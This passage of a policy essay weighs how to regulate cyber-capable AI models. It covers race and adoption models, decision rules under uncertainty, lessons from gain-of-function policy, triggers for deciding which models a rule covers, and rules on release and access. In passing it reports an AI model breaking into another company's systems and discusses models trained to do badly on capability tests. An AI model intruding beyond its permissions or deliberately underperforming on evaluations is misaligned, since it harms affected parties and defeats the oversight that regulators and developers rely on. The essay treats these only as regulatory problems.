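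Cyber-capable models don't fit either version very well, because the race has no finish line and a developer that is behind can still cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster too. Each state then invests less in safety, because its own precautions only partly protect it. That case is closer to what happened in July 2026, when several laboratories had containment failures within weeks of each other.

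Other models are about speed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This formula leaves out accidents, so it assumes from the start what many opponents of regulation argue, that a country becomes less secure if it pauses alone.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different conclusion because its model includes a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of that research, the greater the risk of disaster for both. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they slow down out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, and a government might only have to help the firms settle on the safer one. Firms find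 it harder to hold back if they can hide new capabilities for a while, which is another argument for openness about what laboratories have built. The model is less reassuring about attacks on infrastructure, because a developer may lose very little when a customer uses its AI to shut down a hospital.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule could reduce the risk of catastrophe. In his example, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If only one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only partly, and most of this benefit disappears. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from someone else's scenario and are not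 forecasts, so the direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size.

Gan also finds that the laboratories would slow down if each published its discoveries immediately, since none could get ahead. But Gan is mainly concerned with loss of control over AI, and the conclusion doesn't apply to cyber-capable models, because publishing discoveries about them would give hacking skills directly to attackers.

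Findings also differ on how those who fall behind behave. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model (*Safety Not Guaranteed*, 2022), a lagging state won't use a risky technology before it catches up if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or not very capable. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tested human players, found that those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players in a game risk much less than a company or a state does, but a government still shouldn't count on a lagging rival being careful.

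### Whether to wait and learn

Race models have at least two competitors, whereas *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast a single economy with no rivals should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the industries that adopted it won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that there will ever be one. In the paper's example, that chance falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 such years.

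An industry should adopt the technology when a year's gain is greater than that year's expected loss. The expected loss is the product of the chance that the technology is harmful (0.2 at the start), the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive (0.05), the chance that the industry can't switch back (0.5), and what it would lose by being stuck with the technology. The first three multiply to 0.005.

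In an industry where the yearly damage would be three times its yearly output, the expected loss at the start is about 0.96 times a year's output if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and about 5.25 times if it improves by 3.8 percent. The loss is larger because damage grows with the technology's power. At 3.8 percent, that growth nearly offsets the model's 4 percent annual discount rate, so even distant damage counts almost in full. A technology that improves faster should therefore spread more slowly, taking almost 60 years to reach every industry instead of about 40. The result reverses for industries where the damage would be smaller than the gain.

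Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that private firms adopt the technology too fast because they ignore some of the damage they do to others. One remedy they suggest is to keep it out of the most dangerous industries until it has proved fairly safe.

This seems to conflict with the race models, in which a country that slows down alone may achieve little. They differ because the single-economy model assumes there are no rivals, so waiting only delays the benefits. A country whose rival is 6 months behind can't wait 40 years to learn whether an AI system is safe, because the rival will release one long before then. The single-economy model also assumes that the damage falls on the industries that adopt the technology, but criminals can use AI to attack a hospital that refuses to use it.

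Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few people use the technology. Gans assumes that the harm comes to light only through use. In that case, it may be right to adopt the technology sooner if society can still withdraw it afterwards.

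Suppose a technology has a 35 percent chance of being harmful. Using it brings a benefit of 1, and if it is harmful it also does damage of 4. The expected result in the first period is 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4. But society then knows whether the technology is harmful, and in the 65 percent of cases where it is safe, society gains another 1 in the second period. If that later gain counts for nine-tenths as much, it adds 0.585, which brings the total to 0.185. An official who waited would avoid the expected loss of 0.4 but would never learn whether the technology was safe.

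When adoption can't be undone, Gans's advice depends on the official's starting view. An optimist should slow down, and a pessimist should perhaps allow a little use to learn from it.

Both assumptions are partly true of cyber-capable models. Testers learned a great deal from simulated networks before release, but they could learn only from real attacks which tools criminals would choose. A developer can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights, so Gans's reasoning supports giving defenders early access to a hosted model, and Acemoglu and Lensman's supports more caution about publishing weights.

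### Deciding when people dispute the probabilities

Experts may disagree about the probability used in the worked calculation. Suppose some put the monthly chance of the $50 billion disaster at 0.1 percent and others at 1 percent. A government can do nothing, impose the rule now, or prepare. Preparing means spending $10 million a month on testers, lawyers and a draft rule, and imposing the rule after one month if the danger turns out to be high. The other numbers are the same as before, and all the numbers are invented.

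Decision theorists define the regret of a choice as how much worse it turns out than the best available choice would have. The table gives the regret and the expected loss over 6 months, which includes the cost of the policy.

| In millions of dollars | Loss if the danger is low | Loss if it is high | Regret if low | Regret if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 300 | 3,000 | 0 | 900 |
| Rule now | 534 | 2,100 | 234 | 0 |
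| Prepare | 360 | 2,310 | 60 | 210 |

To use expected value, an official judges how likely the higher estimate is to be right and picks the option with the lowest average loss. Doing nothing is best if that likelihood is below 8 percent, preparing is best between 8 and about 45 percent, and imposing the rule is best above that. The method makes good use of the available evidence. The main objection is that the official may have no sound basis for choosing 20 percent instead of 60, and a precise answer can make a guess look well founded. Scientists have had much the same trouble estimating the pandemic risk of gain-of-function research.

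An official can avoid choosing a probability by finding the largest regret of each option and picking the option with the smallest one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes this largest regret as the greatest distance from the best choice across all possible states of the world. Here the official would prepare, because the largest regret from preparing is $210 million, compared with $234 million for the rule and $900 million for doing nothing. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses this method to choose a climate policy when models disagree.

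The weakness of least regret is that its answer depends on which possibilities are on the list. If someone adds a monthly danger of 5 percent, the largest regret from preparing rises to $1,050 million, and an official using this method would now impose the rule immediately, even if almost nobody believes the 5 percent figure.

Precaution, in its simplest form, means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. The rule is also the choice under this test, because its worst loss, $2,100 million, is the smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that this test and least regret give the same answer only in special cases, though people often confuse them.

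The precautionary principle in law leaves more to judgment. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a European Commission statement from 2000 that the proportionality of a measure "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". The paper also applies legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle to AI. Under this principle, a government may act against a possible catastrophe without conclusive evidence, but should choose the cheapest effective measures.

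A strict rule adopted as a precaution may also cause a catastrophe, for example by delaying a repair that would have stopped an attack on the power grid. A cautious official therefore has reason to fear both a strict rule and a weak one. Winter and Bullock also doubt that the possible harm from AI is "more infinite" than the possible benefit, since powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

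*Radical Optionality* favors keeping options open, which in the table means preparing. Its case rests on the years governments need to build expertise and on three assumptions: AI might transform society within ten years, nobody knows what form this will take or how best to respond, and a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight. The paper therefore supports funding a measure even with a 95 percent chance of wasting the money.

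This argument would justify spending on almost any programme, because almost any programme has a 5 percent chance of helping. Winter and Bullock themselves point out that skilled staff are scarcer than money. But they are right that preparation is cheap compared with either error. In the table it never costs more than $60 million, and it limits the regret in both cases. They also answer the worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Most of their proposals give the government information or expertise, and they deliberately left out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them.

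The main objection is that preparing helps only if officials then act in time. After Bullock (2026) published a short version of the essay, a reader commented on AI Frontiers that deciding when to act is the harder problem. Preparing looks good in the table because officials are assumed to recognise the danger within a month. If they take two months, the largest regret from preparing rises to $360 million, and an official who wants to minimise that figure should impose the rule now. Two months is not long for a government that has to gather evidence, consult companies and defend the rule in court.

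Winter and Bullock partly answer this by supporting rules that take effect when a specified event occurs. Officials could write such a rule now and have it start when, for instance, a model completes a particular attack on a hardened test network. That way, they would argue about the threshold before the danger arrived. If they instead waited for agreement that the danger was unacceptable, each month of argument would cost $150 million in the high-danger case.

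## Deciding what the rule covers, with lessons from gain-of-function research

If officials set a rule's threshold in the wrong place, the rule misses dangerous models and delays harmless ones. American officials have worked on a similar problem in biology since 2012. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and most of it is uncontroversial. The disputed experiments make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly. Officials have tried at least six descriptions of those experiments, hoping to regulate them without stopping other gain-of-function research.

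### A list of viruses, then a pause

In 2011 two teams of scientists altered H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread between people. The altered viruses spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use in place of humans. The United States had no general policy on such work, as Epstein recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). A government advisory board considered the experiments only when the papers were ready to publish. It asked the journals to leave out some details, then reversed itself in March 2012. It had no legal power to enforce either recommendation.

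In January 2012, 39 scientists voluntarily agreed to a 60-day moratorium on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, but kept to it for a year.

Under the government's first policy, issued in March 2012, federally funded work needed extra review if it used one of 15 listed dangerous agents and was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. A list is easy to apply because scientists know which agent they are using, but it goes out of date. In February 2013 the health department finished a stricter framework for experiments on H5N1 bird flu. By that spring another bird flu, H7N9, was killing people in China, and in August the department had to extend the framework to cover it.

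In 2014, government laboratories shipped live anthrax they believed was dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. The White House responded in October by pausing federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. None of the accidents involved such an experiment, so the pause would not have prevented any of them.

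Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder, said in 2017 that the pause had initially halted 21 projects and that ten had later received exceptions. If an exception means that officials wanted the work to continue, the pause wrongly halted nearly half of those projects. Some scientists had complained early on that its scope was unclear. CIDRAP's *Experts debate research pause, gain-of-function issues* describes an editorial in which the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall questioned the pause's value and asked for clarification.

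### Defining the result

The 2017 review framework, known as P3CO, replaced the list with a description of what an experiment would produce. Health department officials had to review any project that scientists could reasonably expect to enhance a pathogen into one likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, regardless of the starting microbe. Some researchers objected that nobody can know an experiment's result in advance. Epstein, a policy analyst at RAND, answers that a review after the experiment would come too late to decide whether to do it.

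In seven years, only four projects went through this review. Officials approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of another and turned one down. Yet in a survey Epstein cites, biosafety professionals said in 63 of 361 answers that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the work was escaping review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring. Only four reviews could result from either a precise trigger or a broken one. To find out which, someone has to check a sample of the projects whose scientists said the rule didn't apply.

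The definition also left a lot to judgement. NIH was helping to pay for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that put spike proteins from various bat coronaviruses onto another virus. It decided that neither the pause nor P3CO applied, but it required the laboratory to stop work and report the result if a modified virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. In a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, insisted that it was not. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci used it for work that required P3CO review, so both could be right.

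A replacement policy, published in May 2024, covered pathogens that cause moderate as well as severe disease, since COVID-19 had shown how much damage a moderately virulent virus can do. It also ended the exemptions that P3CO had given to vaccine and surveillance work. But it dropped the requirement that Epstein considers most important, that the new pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Without that requirement, a scientist could build a pathogen that would otherwise never have threatened anyone and defend the work as adding to basic knowledge.

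Universities had prepared for the new rules, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order telling his science office to revise or replace them within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement took more than 14 months. Meanwhile the order suspended federal funding for work that might count as dangerous.

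The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research falls under the ban if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, a wider range of hosts and resistance to useful drugs. If a project might meet this definition, a new independent body has about 90 days to review it. The table compares this policy with the earlier ones.

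| Policy | Work it covered | Who decided | Left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2012 | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | The scientists | Anyone who hadn't agreed to it |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Enhancing influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | Funding agencies | Other pathogens; work without federal money |
| P3CO, 2017 | Creating a highly transmissible and virulent pathogen | The health department, above the funding agency | Vaccine and surveillance work; work without federal money |
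| 2024 policy | The same, but including moderate disease | Reviewers above the funding agency | Work without federal money |
| Executive order, 2025 | Possible "dangerous gain-of-function" work | Federal agencies | Work without federal money |
| 2026 policy | Seven outcomes, if they could seriously harm society | Funding agencies, advised by the independent body | Most private work; most purely computational work |

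The main novelty of the new policy is its ban, which NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the first explicit one. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to a risk-based approach. That is true of some of the older rules, but P3CO had already adopted a risk-based approach for the most dangerous category in 2017.

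The ban makes a vague definition a bigger problem. Under P3CO, a project that met the definition could still go ahead if its benefits justified the risk. Now reviewers mainly decide whether a project meets the definition, and if it does, it gets no federal money. A scientist who grows tuberculosis bacteria alongside a new drug, to learn how resistance develops, might be seeking one of the seven outcomes. Whether the work is legal to fund would then depend on how reviewers read "significant negative societal consequences". A footnote lets them weigh the benefits of developing treatments but gives no method for doing so. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) worry that the restrictions will leave the country less ready for an outbreak. Agencies have until January 2027 to put the policy fully into practice,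 so it is too early to count its mistakes.

The 2026 policy does address one weakness of P3CO by requiring scientists to state in writing whether their work meets the definition. They can lose up to five years of federal funding for a false statement, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that work falls outside the definition. Even if it audited a full quarter and every audit found the truth, a scientist who made one false statement would have a 75 percent chance of escaping detection, though that chance would fall to about 32 percent for someone who made four.

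### What the rules never reached

All of these federal policies applied through federal funding. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must now report dangerous work it does with other funds, but a private company that takes none is only encouraged to follow the rules. The government would need new regulations or a new law to stop that company's dangerous work. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) criticizes many earlier oversight schemes for the same gap, which left much of the private sector with only voluntary commitments.

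Foreign work is even harder to cover. During the pause, Scientific American pointed out that the United States was a major funder of these experiments but not the only one. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two ferret teams, works in Rotterdam and had funding from the European Union and NIH, so his laboratory could lose American support without moving or closing.

It is unclear whether the pause pushed any work abroad. In 2017, its last year, 14 laboratories were studying bird flu modified to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. The field had evidently survived, but a count from a single year can't show whether any work had moved. Displacement may have mattered less than the work that the pause never covered. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that only a quarter of the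 relevant research takes place in the United States. If that is roughly right, even a perfect American ban that pushed no work abroad would leave most of the danger in place.

### The odds of a pandemic from a laboratory

Much of the argument over which experiments to cover was about how dangerous they were. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used accident reports to estimate the risk. American laboratories at the second-highest level of containment had reported four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years between 2004 and 2010, a rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak at 5 to 60 percent. Together these figures give each laboratory a 0.01 to 0.12 percent chance of starting a pandemic each year. Fourteen laboratories working for ten years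 at those rates would have a 1.4 to about 15 percent chance of starting at least one.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied in January 2015 that his own laboratory would start an outbreak less than once every 33 billion years, about 40 million times less often than the upper estimate. He calculated this figure by multiplying a series of reductions. The table lists these reductions beside the objections from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

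| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Divides the risk by about | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| None of the reported infections involved a virus, and only ten people have access | 14 | He left out infections with bacteria but kept the time worked in bacterial laboratories |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | The accident record already includes many vaccinated workers |
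| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | An altered virus may resist them |
| Infected staff would shed less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more likely, if anyone notices the infection in time |
| Quarantine | 100 | It also requires someone to notice |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets | 2 | The experiments were supposed to show what could happen in humans |

The objection to the first line is partly statistical. If something has not happened in n years of observation, the usual upper limit for its yearly rate is 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95 percent of the time. With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the limit is 0.15 percent, only slightly below the 0.2 percent that Fouchier wanted to replace. Even this limit is too low, because many of those laboratories did not work on viruses.

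More seriously, Fouchier treated the safeguards as if they failed independently. In three accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of the secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless. The people who received it had none of the protections in the table. Suppose that one infection in a hundred happens this way. Using the other side's upper figures, the yearly risk from those cases alone is 0.002 × 0.01 × 0.6, or one pandemic every 83,000 years. That risk is small, but it is 400,000 times Fouchier's figure, and better cabinets would not reduce it.

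Fouchier was right that his laboratory was safer than average, and his critics had no better estimate than his of how much safer. He was also right that learning how flu pandemics start could save many lives, since they have arisen naturally about every 30 years. But he played down the danger by doubting that a virus adapted to ferrets tells us much about humans, and that doubt also makes the experiment less useful. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that he had earlier called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

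A government-commissioned analysis by Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an American lab accident at 0.002 to 0.1 percent, still a fiftyfold range. Some experts told Undark that nobody can produce reliable figures from the existing data. That seems right for the absolute risk, though the analysis showed which assumptions mattered. An AI developer can easily repeat Fouchier's mistake by multiplying the failure rates of its classifier, identity checks and monitoring as if they were independent, even though someone who steals the weights gets past all three at once.

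### Four ways to define a dangerous model

The scope of a rule for cyber-capable models could depend on the amount of computation used in training, test results, intended use or type of developer. The examples below are invented.

Training compute is the number of calculations it takes to train a model. A common estimate is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 calculations. If the rule covered only models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, this model would be exempt. It would still be exempt if its developer then taught it to write exploits by distilling a stronger model, which might add 1 percent to the total. A video generator that took 2 × 10^26 calculations would need a review, even if it couldn't write code.

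Compute has the same weakness as the list of viruses, since both describe inputs rather than results. It was always a rough guide to what a model can do, and advances in post-training have made it rougher. But its great advantage is that a developer knows the figure before training starts.

A rule can fail because of its wording as well as its number. The 2024 biology policy covered the modification of "any pathogen", so it missed work that makes a harmless microbe dangerous, as Epstein noticed. An AI rule on modified versions of a covered model would similarly miss a new model trained from scratch on the covered model's answers.

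A rule based on test results comes closest to targeting the danger itself, as P3CO's definition did. AI regulators have one advantage over the biologists, because they can test a finished model before its release instead of predicting what it will do. But they need enough attempts for the results to be reliable. Suppose a rule covers any model that succeeds in at least half of its attempts on a simulated network. With ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40 percent has a 37 percent chance of being wrongly covered, and one with a true rate of 60 percent has a 17 percent chance of being missed. With 40 attempts, these chances fall to about 13 and 7 percent.

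More attempts won't help if the developer has trained the model to do badly on that test, or if users can restore the skill later. This is a real concern with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot weakened before publishing the weights. Testers would have to try retraining such a model before calling it safe. Testing also can't prevent an accident during the test itself. For that period, officials need a prediction, or a condition like the one NIH set for the coronavirus work: if a model still in training passes a certain score, the developer must stop and report it before continuing.

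Intended use works badly as a trigger for rules on general models. A rule about tools designed for hacking would have missed Mythos Preview, a general model. It would also catch a modest program that a small security company sells to hospitals for checking their passwords, because the company advertises it as an attack simulator. An exemption for defensive products would be easy to abuse, since any seller can describe its product as defensive. P3CO's exemptions for vaccines and surveillance had the same flaw. The 2024 policy was right to remove them, because a worthy purpose doesn't make a pathogen less contagious.

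Yet removing every exemption would also restrict defenders. Suppose an engineer at a water utility patches a pump controller, then asks a model to attack the old flaw to check that the patch works. If the rule covers any help with writing exploits, she needs permission, and if that takes three weeks, she may just assume the patch works. A better exemption would cover specific activities, such as testing equipment that the user demonstrably controls or reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it. The countries that control exports of intrusion software eventually chose this type of exemption. It requires evidence about the work, which is harder to fake than a statement of good intentions.

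The type of developer is the easiest thing to check. A rule for companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research would cover the leading laboratories and whatever they are testing in private. But it would also cover a carmaker that spends that much on driving software, and it would miss a 40-person company that adapts a Chinese open-weight model to break into banks. American biology policy has had a similar gap since 2012, because it has identified dangerous work partly by who paid for it.

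### Putting the triggers together

These triggers work better in combination. Suppose developers release 200 models a year that can write code, and 5 are dangerous. A good test that catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would flag, on average, 4.5 dangerous models and almost 10 harmless ones a year. About two-thirds of the developers facing restrictions would therefore face them for harmless models.

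Officials could instead test only models above a compute threshold. If that left 30 models, 4 of them dangerous, the test would on average catch 3.6 of the dangerous ones and flag only 1.3 harmless ones. The number of tests would fall by 85 percent, but 1.4 dangerous models a year would go undetected instead of 0.5, most of them because nobody had tested them. Officials could find some of these by testing a random sample of models below the threshold, much as the 2026 biology policy allows audits of scientists who say it doesn't apply to them. If they keep finding dangerous models in the sample, the threshold is too high.

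It also makes sense for officials to use each trigger for the duty it suits. Spending and compute are known early, so officials can use them to decide who must have secure test facilities and report accidents. They can use test results to decide how a finished model is released to the public, and the model's capability gain over existing tools to decide when a restriction is no longer useful. If they use one trigger for all three purposes, they will probably set it low enough to prevent accidents and end up restricting hundreds of ordinary products.

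Biology's requirement that a new pathogen be a credible future threat is meant to stop scientists from creating a danger that would otherwise never exist. Adding it to an AI rule would block almost nothing. An open-weight rival is only four to seven months behind, so almost any hacking skill that an American laboratory develops is a credible future threat. That is also why defenders want to study these models early.

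### How far the comparison holds

People have compared AI with gain-of-function research for several years. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) proposed borrowing from the oversight of risky biology. The paper would call a technology dual-use if that technology could demonstrably do large-scale harm through malice or negligence. This summer a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, used the history of gain-of-function research to argue that governments should regulate AI more seriously.

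Gain-of-function research and AI development are alike in at least two ways. Virologists made H5N1 more transmissible to learn how a pandemic might begin, and AI laboratories run models with their safeguards off to learn how an attack might go. Both create some of the danger they study. Both fields also rely on people to judge their own work. A virologist states whether her experiment is dangerous, and an AI developer usually runs the first tests on its own model and decides what they mean. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* recommends a neutral arbiter that is neither hostile to scientists nor their sponsor. NIH has often failed that standard because it both funds research and oversees it. A government department that wanted to buy a model, or to promote the national industry, would have a similar conflict of interest in judging whether that model was dangerous.

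Many virologists reject the comparison, or at least the way AI companies use it. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) discusses a September letter in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described researchers using Claude to modify viruses and called for regulation. The virologist Kristian Andersen thought several of the examples were ordinary basic research given frightening names. He also objected that a company could decide for itself which research was dangerous and then shut it down, a complaint much like one Hugging Face's security staff could have made in July.

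Honigsbaum, who says he can't judge whether the wider warnings are exaggerated, points out that turning a design for a new virus into a real one takes an advanced laboratory and people willing to do dangerous experiments in it. The 2026 policy relies on this step. It leaves most purely computational research alone but applies when a scientist proposes to make the resulting organism. Software has no equivalent step because a working exploit is already a weapon, so a rule that applied only once someone built something physical would never apply. However, a software maker can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, while a new vaccine takes months at best, and a power outage doesn't reproduce as a virus does. The worst pandemic is therefore probably worse than the worst cyberattack, even if the cyberattack is easier to carry out.

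In the satire *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, Rasmussen (2026) uses the comparison against AI companies. She retells this year's AI containment failures as if viruses had leaked from rival laboratories, and asks why companies with that record should lecture virologists, who answer to institutional, local and federal regulators. Her complaint about the companies is fair, but her claim that virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks is less convincing. American policy never fully covered private work, and the government reviewed only four projects under P3CO.

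Some differences between the two fields affect whether a rule designed for biology could work for AI at all. The government could pause the flu experiments by withholding its money. The leading AI companies have investors and paying customers, so the same threat would barely slow them, and they have far more reason to argue that a rule doesn't apply to them. Fourteen laboratories were doing the disputed flu work in 2017, few enough to inspect individually. A popular AI model has millions of users, and if its weights are public, nobody knows who they are. Copying a model's files also doesn't require the skill and laboratory needed to copy a virus.

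Speed may matter most in deciding what the rule covers. The funding pause lasted 38 months before the health department had a replacement ready. At the current lag of four to seven months, open-weight developers could match the American frontier between five and nine times in that period. The biologists could argue about a definition for years because H5N1 stayed roughly as dangerous as it had been, but an AI definition will need revision several times a year. Epstein recommends that any law on private pathogen research leave the details likely to change to regulations, which an agency can amend without waiting for Congress. For AI, those details would include the test, the passing score and the models used for comparison.

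## Choosing rules for release and access

After officials decide which models a rule covers, they must decide what to require of their developers. The lightest rules only require developers to publish their safety plans, while the strictest forbid release without the government's permission. Most laws combine several of the types of rule in this table.

| Rule, from lightest to heaviest | Error it mainly guards against | Exposure to displacement | Sign that it is failing |
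|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and incident reports | Too little control | Low, because complying is cheap | Victims or journalists reveal incidents first |
| Outside audits | Too little control | Low | Companies with clean audits have serious accidents |
| Testing before release | Both, if the tests have a deadline | Moderate, and higher if tests are slow | Models queue for testing, or attackers soon find what testers missed |
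| Staged access | Both | High once a rival publishes an equal model | Flaws pile up unrepaired, or outsiders get in |
| Liability | Too little control | Moderate, because foreign developers are hard to sue | Victims can't trace the model or collect damages |
| Licensing | Too little control | High | Defenders switch to foreign models while applications wait |

### How the rules work

A safety plan describes how a developer will test a model for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Requiring developers to publish such plans is the nearest thing to a consensus on regulating frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The requirement doesn't delay releases, but developers choose what to promise, and if a regulator can fine them for breaking a promise, they have a reason to promise little.

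The usefulness of incident reports depends on how the law defines an incident. Under California's SB 53, the theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if somebody dies or is hurt. The other qualifying incidents are a catastrophe, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of one, except in a test designed to provoke deception. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, so a lawyer could argue that the company had nothing to report. A simpler definition, such as any unauthorised entry by a model into someone else's computers, would have covered the break-in.

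An auditor checks whether a developer keeps its promises. The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who gives a bad report may lose a client. In supporters' statements about one of the bills in Congress, collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, wants a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes. Competition could just as easily reward the most lenient verifier, so making verifiers accountable for outcomes matters more than making them compete. A regulator could also assign auditors to companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for the democratic governance of frontier AI, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

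The institute also warns that the strength of a rule requiring tests before release depends on the capacity of the agency that runs them. Suppose one government team takes 30 days to test a model, or about 12 models a year, while five developers each submit four models a year. After a year, eight models would be waiting, and a new one would wait about eight months for its turn, longer than the four to seven months that open-weight rivals currently need to catch up. A second team would remove the queue, so in this case hiring testers would do more good than redrafting the law.

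Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens. In principle, this prevents accidents without delaying releases. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a safeguard costs $60 million and lowers the chance of a $50 billion disaster by half a percentage point. It saves society $250 million on average. A developer that could pay at most $5 billion saves only $25 million, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Only a developer that could lose at least $12 billion would. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to sell it. Victims would also have to prove which model an attacker used, which is difficult when many models could have written the same exploit.

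Testing and licensing can involve the same tests and officials. The main difference is that if the officials do nothing, a testing rule with a deadline lets the developer release the model once the time runs out, while a licensing rule makes it keep waiting.

### Giving defenders a head start

Of these rules, only staged access treats defenders differently from attackers. Anthropic's partners have found thousands of flaws through Project Glasswing, but finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the patch.

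Suppose partners find 1,000 serious flaws a month and maintainers can repair 300. After five months, a rival publishes an equally good model, and half of all users have installed each patch. By then, partners have found 5,000 flaws and maintainers have repaired 1,500. Since only half of users are protected against those, the programme has provided 15 percent of the protection it would have if every flaw had been repaired and every user had installed the patches. Repairing flaws twice as fast would double that protection, but finding them twice as fast would not increase it.

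Some maintainers, including those of the Linux kernel, now patch flaws much faster. Figures on how many hospitals and utilities installed the patches are much harder to find, though a programme like this should publish them. In his June executive order, published in the Federal Register, President Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which to repair first. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle.

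OpenAI has a similar group of vetted defenders, called Daybreak. It also staged the release of a general model, GPT-5.6, giving it to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Twelve days is enough time for partners to test a model and perhaps fix some urgent flaws in their own code, but it does almost nothing for a water utility that patches once a quarter. By comparison, Glasswing's partners had a head start of about two months over the public.

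Glasswing's first partners were mostly large technology companies. This makes some sense, since a patch from Microsoft protects thousands of hospitals that can't search Windows for flaws themselves. But a utility may run a small manufacturer's pump controller that no partner has examined. Foreign defenders have also had to wait. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, only for a set of American organisations, and was still coordinating with the government about the rest of its partners at home and abroad.

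Admitting more defenders makes leaks more likely. If each partner has a 1 percent chance of letting an outsider in, and the partners' mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 39 percent with 50 partners and 99 percent with 500. At least one group has already got into Mythos through a vendor. When a model is hosted, the developer can close the account once it notices the intrusion, so the risk of leaks is a better reason to watch partners closely than to keep the list short.

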